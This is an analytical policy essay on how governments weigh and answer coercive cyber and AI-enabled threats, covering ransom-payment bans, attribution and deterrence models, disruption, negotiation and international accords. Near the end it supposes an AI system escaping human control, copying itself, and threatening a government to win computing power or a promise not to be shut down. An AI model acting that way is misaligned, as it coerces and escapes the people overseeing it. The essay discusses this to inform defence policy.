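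The threatened state also needs to know whether the sender controls the capability, because the sender may have bought the evidence or stolen it from whoever carried out the attack. A sender who does control the capability can usually pass a harmless test that the state chooses, as ransomware gangs do when they decrypt a few files for free.

Control includes being able to stop. The AI agent in the JadePuffer attack lost its victim's data, so nobody could have returned it. Let *k* be the chance that the sender can call off the harm. If it can't, complying changes nothing, so the most the target should concede becomes

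*q × H × k × (r − s)*

After the convincing demonstration in the first table, the target should concede at most 45. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the sender can stop the attack, that maximum falls to 22.5. Someone who releases hundreds of AI agents may have no reliable way to recall them, so whether the sender can stop an attack will probably matter more than it used to.

Engineers can check whether the sender has more capabilities in reserve by looking for flaws similar to any it reveals and for other signs of the same intruder. If they find a second way into the system themselves, that is much better evidence than the sender's word. The government can judge whether compliance would end the danger by looking at how the sender treated others who complied and whether anyone else could do the same harm.

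All this takes time, and the value of that time can be estimated. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that the capability is real, with *H* at 100, *r* at 0.6, *s* at 0.1 and a demand of 30. It would lose 30 on average by refusing and 35 by complying, so it should refuse. If it could first find out whether the capability was real, it would give in to a real threat and lose 40, or ignore a bluff and lose nothing, for an average loss of 20. Finding out is therefore worth up to 10, a third of the demand, so even a government that expects to refuse should ask for more time.

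Governments have five main ways to respond, and they usually combine several.

| Response | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all concessions | Makes later threats less profitable | The country suffers the harm if the threat is real |
| Repair and recover | Lowers *H* | Takes time, and some harm is permanent |
| Threaten retaliation | Lowers *r* | Needs someone to punish |
| Disrupt the actor | Lowers *q* and *r* | May provoke the attack |
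| Negotiate | Can lower *D* and *s* | May encourage more demands |

### Refusing all concessions

With the first table's convincing demonstration, a government loses 54 on average if it refuses and 39 if it complies, so refusing loses it 15 more today. It recovers that only if refusing prevents later threats. If it would also lose 39 to each later threat of the same kind, refusing is worthwhile when giving in would bring, on average, at least 0.4 extra threats.

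The benefit depends on coercers knowing about the policy and believing it. A government may sincerely promise never to give in, but once a real threat arrives, it can save 15 by breaking the promise. A coercer who sees this will make the threat anyway. The government has the same commitment problem as someone who threatens an attack that would leave them worse off if they carried it out.

A law against paying ransoms can help because it takes the decision away from a frightened hospital manager. But it will deter gangs only if they believe that victims will obey it and that ministers won't make an exception when patients are in danger. Gangs may test the law by attacking a few hospitals. A government that expects to give way would do better not to pass the law, because the hospitals would suffer the attacks and the gangs would still get paid.

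### The British ban on ransom payments

On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is not yet law. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the government will include it in the National Security Bill and give more details in a cyber plan later in December. Zorz's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that the ban will also cover payments to gangs that only steal data, and that organisations that pay anyway could face fines. Many central government departments already can't pay ransoms, according to Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*.

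Other organisations will still be free to pay, unless the payment would breach sanctions. Medium and large ones will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, points out that an earlier proposal would have made victims tell officials before they paid, so that the government could block illegal payments. Under the new plan, they will report payments only afterwards.

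The government will tell companies whether they count as critical infrastructure, but for security reasons it won't publish the list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who couldn't tell whether a victim was allowed to pay, a spokesperson did not reply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang earns an average of 40 from attacking a company that can pay and 4 from attacking one that can't. If the list is secret and the gang thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, it expects to earn 22. If an attack costs 10, the gang will attack every such company, although a public list would protect the ones that can't pay. If an attack costs 25, secrecy protects all of them, including those that can pay. AI is making attacks cheaper, which favours publishing the list. The choice matters less for hospitals and schools, because any gang can look up whether they are covered.

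In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, held a workshop for 38 people, mostly security executives, lawyers, insurers and officials. Zorz reports that some of them expected little effect on the number of attacks, because most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable and don't single out Britain. Gangs would also lose little income, because British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total.

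A ban can also give gangs a new threat. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Enough with the Sticks* (2021) argues that a gang could take a secret payment and then demand more money for not reporting it to the authorities. This would raise *s*, because a victim who paid would be easier to blackmail. Victims who understood this would have another reason not to pay, but any who had already paid would have a strong incentive to avoid the police.

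Some states disguise sabotage as ransomware. *Public Sector Off Limits* (Starinac, 2025) suggests that this would be easier to recognize if everyone knew that British hospitals can't pay ransoms, because an attack on one would then look less like crime and more like the work of a government. That inference would be risky while many gangs still attack without checking who can pay.

### American state laws

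American states have had bans for longer, though they differ a good deal.

| State | Rule for public bodies |
|---|---|
| North Carolina | No payments and no communication with attackers; includes schools and the state university |
| Florida | No payments by state agencies, counties or municipalities; they must report attacks within 12 hours |
| Ohio | Local governments may pay only after a formal public vote |
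| New York | Municipalities must report incidents and ransom demands |

North Carolina was the first state to ban ransom payments, and StateScoop reports that its ban covers the whole public sector. Florida's ban followed on 1 July 2022, according to Hunton's *Florida enacts law prohibiting state agencies from paying cyber ransoms*. It appears to exclude school districts and universities. *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025) describes a rule that took effect in September 2025. Voting in public prevents a town from paying quietly, but it also shows the gang which way the town is leaning. Bleakley Platt & Schmidt's *A New Era for Municipal Cybersecurity* describes New York's 2025 law.

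Nobody has shown that these laws reduce attacks. Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion* says that they haven't deterred hackers, citing Florida, which had the largest ransomware data breach of any American government body in 2024. One breach in a very large state is weak evidence, since Florida might have had more attacks without the ban. A proper test would compare attacks on covered and uncovered organisations before and after each law. It would also have to check whether gangs put more pressure on victims who can still pay, as an analyst told StateScoop they might.

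A North Carolina official made a more modest claim to Government Technology that is easier to believe, that with negotiations "off the table", victims and the state's response team can concentrate on restoring services. Another official made much the same point in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*. A ban might be worth having for this reason even if it deterred nobody, provided the response team is good.

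These laws all deal with money, so they would not stop a government from releasing a prisoner or dropping sanctions because of a threat. A legislature would also find it hard to ban policy concessions in a way that a later government couldn't repeal.

### Reducing the harm

Repairing systems and preparing to recover work even when no one knows who sent the threat, which is a large advantage over every other response. They also make a refusal more believable. If a hospital can restore its records in two days, a gang has little reason to doubt that the hospital will obey a payment ban.

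The British government has set aside £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves against cyber attacks and recover from them. It will also spend £60 million on a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence. The Cabinet Office estimates that cyber attacks cost British organisations £15 billion a year, so these sums look small, although the government expects companies to pay for most of their own security.

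Defending against a particular threat can also be wasteful, because the threat may be a bluff, as it perhaps was in South Korea. Governments should therefore prefer measures that help against many attackers, such as tested backups and manual controls, to measures that address only the latest threat.

Some harm cannot be undone, such as the publication of stolen medical records or the release of a new pathogen. When a threat involves harm of this kind, a government has to persuade the sender not to act.

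### Retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

Threatening to retaliate can deter an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The usual difficulty is attribution, which means identifying the attacker. If the victim has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the attacker can expect only half the punishment.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, found that the problem goes deeper than this. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who did it. The defender gains something by retaliating against the right attacker and loses something by hitting the wrong one. It can make three mistakes:

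- It sees an attack when there was none (a false alarm).
- It misses an attack.
- It blames the wrong attacker.

The defender judges the evidence partly by how each suspect usually behaves, so one aggressive state makes it harder to blame the others. Suppose, for illustration, that states A and B attack equally often, and that the evidence points to the true attacker 80 per cent of the time and to the other state 20 per cent. When it points to B, the defender can be 80 per cent sure that B attacked, which is enough if it retaliates only when at least 70 per cent sure. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, evidence against B is as likely to come from a misread attack by A as from a real attack by B. The defender can then be only 50 per cent sure and does not retaliate. B can attack without facing retaliation, and will probably do so more often.

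In the model, attackers prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Real attackers seem to understand this. American officials say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. After the Sony hack, North Korea was easy to blame.

Honest mistakes about who is behind an attack can be dangerous too. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Defense Department found intruders in its networks and at first blamed Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in California and Israel.

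### When better attribution weakens deterrence

One might expect any improvement in attribution to strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements do and others can backfire.

Detecting more attacks helps deterrence if the newly detected attacks are as easy to attribute as the others. Reducing false alarms also helps, because a state that gets punished for attacks that never happened has less reason to hold back. Missing an attack is better for deterrence than blaming the wrong state, because it makes the remaining accusations more reliable.

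Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender detects ten attacks a year that leave a certain trace, eight by A and two by B. Each time, the defender is 80 per cent sure that A is responsible and retaliates against A. Better sensors then detect five more attacks by B that leave the same trace. A now accounts for only 8 of 15, about 53 per cent, so the defender stops retaliating and no longer deters A, even though it knows more than before.

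Demanding too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose that 100 attacks point to A, which carried out 80 of them, and that the defender retaliates every time. A new forensic test proves A's guilt in 40 cases and gives no result in the other 60. A carried out 40 of those 60, or 67 per cent, which is just below the defender's threshold. The defender now makes no false accusations, but A's chance of punishment has fallen from 100 to 50 per cent. (These examples keep the number of attacks fixed. In the model, attackers would respond by attacking more.)

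A defender would do better if it could commit in advance, for example to retaliating in those 67 per cent cases even though it would later prefer not to. But in their earlier essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. They would also direct extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones but are those whose attacks are easy to trace or that would suffer badly from retaliation.

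The model ends when the defender retaliates, but in a real crisis the attacker might strike back. The model also assumes that the defender always gains by punishing the right attacker, so it leaves out doubt about whether the defender would follow through, which weakens most threats of retaliation.

AI may make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that it could produce weapons that are very difficult to trace, such as sophisticated cyber attacks or slow-acting pathogens, and create disinformation that hides the culprit. They work at or with Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

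A recent attack on Taiwan gives some support to their concern. In July 2026 someone used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and break into at least 85 accounts. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Israeli security firm that described the attack could not tell which AI model the attackers had used. If the model came from an American developer, that developer might have had account records to share, though knowing the model would not by itself have identified the attacker. If the attackers had downloaded a model and run it themselves, there would be no such records.

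Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that the American government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation. It has more trouble proving this in public without revealing its sources. Deterrence only requires the attacker to believe that the government knows who did it and will act, but allies may want to see proof before they help.

### What a demand gives away

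A coercer has to tell the target what it wants. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that this makes anonymity much less useful than people assume. The demand reveals something the coercer values, which the target can threaten without knowing who the coercer is. For example, if an anonymous message tells a government to lift sanctions on a country, the government can announce that it will tighten them after any attack.

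Blagden uses the Stuxnet attack on Natanz as an example. Iran could not be certain who was responsible, but the likely suspects all cared about the security of America's allies in the Middle East, so Iran could have threatened those allies. In Blagden's view, Iran failed to deter the attack because it was militarily weak, not because the attackers were anonymous.

The argument works best when the target government can deny the sender what it asked for, and less well when punishment also falls on others who want the same thing. Suppose five states would benefit if the demand were met, and the target punishes all five for a threat from any one of them. A state that expected the others to send threats anyway would have less reason to hold back, because it would be punished regardless. The four states that hadn't sent the threat might also retaliate.

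An enemy could frame another state by making a demand in its name. Blagden suggests that an innocent state could clear itself by publicly giving up whatever the attack would have won for it. That would be convincing because a guilty state would lose what it attacked to gain. But it takes time, and a government that fears another attack may not wait.

### Disrupting the actor

A government can also try to stop the sender from carrying out the threat, by arresting people, seizing their servers or breaking into their networks. Since 2024 Britain has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains behind two hacking tools that a group of contractors had built for clients including China's Ministry of State Security. The seizure came more than eight years after the group began operating in May 2018, according to Lee.

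Disruption can work without persuading anyone, but only if the actor can be found and can't replace what it loses. For example, an AI company can close an extortionist's account, but that won't help if the extortionist runs a downloaded model.

Disrupting a sender's capability seems safest before a threat arrives, or once the government is confident that it has found everything the sender could use. Seizing a gang's servers may destroy the only copies of its victims' decryption keys, and a sender who expects to lose a capability has a reason to use it first. Blagden makes a similar point about states. American policy since 2018 has included disrupting hostile hackers before they attack, which could encourage rivals to strike early in a crisis.

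### Talking without conceding

An agency that refuses to pay a ransom can still talk to the attackers to ask for proof, gain time for repairs and learn how they behave. Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms* says that Florida's law appears to allow this, while North Carolina's forbids any communication with the attackers. Florida's rule is better on this point. North Carolina's ban may convince gangs that nobody will bargain, but its agencies lose useful evidence while they are still working out how serious the attack is.

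Negotiation can also make a concession safer if the government decides to make one. The government can ask the sender to drop the largest demand, carry out the exchange in stages, or bring in a third party to check that both sides comply. The sender's later conduct may be easy to observe if the sender is a state, but it usually isn't if the sender is an unknown gang.

The case against talking to whoever made the threat is that it suggests the government might give in. Private contact reduces this risk, but if it leaked, a government that had publicly ruled out concessions would look dishonest and its next refusal would be less convincing. If a government's policy is to talk to anyone but make no concessions, it should therefore say so in advance.

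### Whom deterrence does not reach

Retaliation can't deter someone who has nothing the government can find and threaten. Blagden accepts that his argument doesn't apply to people who hack for fun, because they have no political cause to threaten, and may not apply to those who only want money. He is somewhat reassured that such people were less able to cause mass destruction. That was reasonable in 2020, but it is less so now that a model can take over a defended network for a few hundred dollars.

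Criminals who want money can still be deterred if they expect not to get any. The people hardest to deter are those who want to do the harm for its own sake, or who think they will lose everything whatever they do. Against them, a government has to rely on disruption and defence.

Generous and colleagues think that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful AI system outside human control. Deterrence only works on an opponent that notices threats, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour. Sanctions, lawsuits or even bombing might not deter an AI system that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power. Generous and colleagues recommend closer monitoring, keeping detection methods out of AI training data, and preparing teams to respond if such a system escapes.

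They may be too pessimistic about a system that makes demands. An AI that threatened a government would want something the government could grant or refuse, such as computing power or a promise not to shut it down. It would also have to expect its words to influence people, which suggests some ability to bargain. But the AI would find it extremely difficult to assure the government that it would keep its word, because the government might not know how many copies existed or whether one copy would honour another's promise. *s* could therefore be close to *r*, which would leave the government little reason to concede.

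A state might also try to escape blame by pretending that an AI system had acted on its own. Governments could announce in advance that they will hold any state responsible for attacks by AI systems that its agencies or contractors deploy. That would give states a reason to keep control of their systems, though it would not deter the systems themselves.

### A proposed American strategy

In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues proposed that the United States adopt a national AI deterrence strategy. It would aim to stop other states from stealing American AI models, sabotaging data centres or coercing people who work on AI. It would not cover threats made against the United States using AI, so it addresses only a small part of the problem.

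The strategy would have two parts. A detailed and mostly secret document would guide officials on how to respond to different kinds of attack, with options such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties. In a short public statement, the government would warn other countries that attacks would have consequences, without specifying them. Researchers would first need to work out what existing law allows and how rivals would interpret different threats. No government office is currently responsible for developing the strategy.

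Because most of the best AI systems belong to private companies, a foreign government may reasonably wonder whether the United States would retaliate for an attack on one. A public commitment to retaliate, made before an attack, is more useful than a surprise response afterwards.

Gekker and colleagues also recognize that a rigid promise could force the United States to escalate over something minor, while a vague one might not deter anybody. Naming AI systems as strategic assets could also advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are. Penalties might discourage a rival from stealing models for profit, but a rival that fears an American decisive strategic advantage would probably need some assurance before it gave up on sabotage, and the proposal does little to resolve this difficulty.

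### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

International agreements could make dangerous capabilities easier to assess and could lead states to respond together. The two most recent efforts would help a little with assessment but would do almost nothing to bring about a joint response.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing of AI "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

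Shared alerts could help a government that has just received a threat, because another country might have seen the same sender or method. But the reported terms include no promise to refrain from coercion or to help a country that faces it.

The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the compact's aims are human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

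If rival governments accepted independent checks, they might have less reason to fear a secret breakthrough, but these checks are the part of the Compact they are least likely to accept for military systems. A shared principle that people must stay in control would make it harder for a state to excuse an attack by blaming its AI, but it would not help anyone stop a system that had already escaped. As described so far, the Compact has no stated consequences for states that break it.

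### States without frontier AI

Most governments have no leading AI developer within their borders. They may face attackers with better models than their own defenders can use, and they can't threaten to retaliate in kind. Blagden's argument for deterrence applies mainly to countries powerful enough to punish an attacker severely.

States' best options don't require a frontier model. Costa Rica didn't have one when it refused Conti's ransom demand, and any country can keep offline backups, practise running hospitals on paper and replace its most exposed equipment. A country with few important systems may find this easier than a large one. It can also use open-weight models to look for flaws in its systems.

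Such a country has to depend on outside suppliers for better tools. Agreements with more than one supplier would make it harder for any of them to exert pressure by withdrawing access. Arranging emergency access before a crisis would be sensible, because a supplier can ask for much more from a government whose power grid has just failed.

Allies can retaliate when a small country can't. The United States has had a programme since 2018 to coordinate allied responses to cyber attacks, although Blagden notes that each ally may be tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose ten countries could each do 5 units of harm to an attacker. Together they could threaten 50, but if the attacker thinks each has only a 40 per cent chance of joining in, it expects 20 and would still go ahead with an attack worth 30 to it. A smaller group whose members had firmly agreed to act might deter more than a large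 one that had only promised to consult.

Governments that share evidence about attacks can also make it harder for one attacker to hide behind another. Baliga and colleagues criticise the habit of planning deterrence one rival at a time, because leaving some attackers alone gives cover to the rest. Attackers could practise on a small country that nobody helps, and may later use the methods they develop there against the networks of the countries that did not help.
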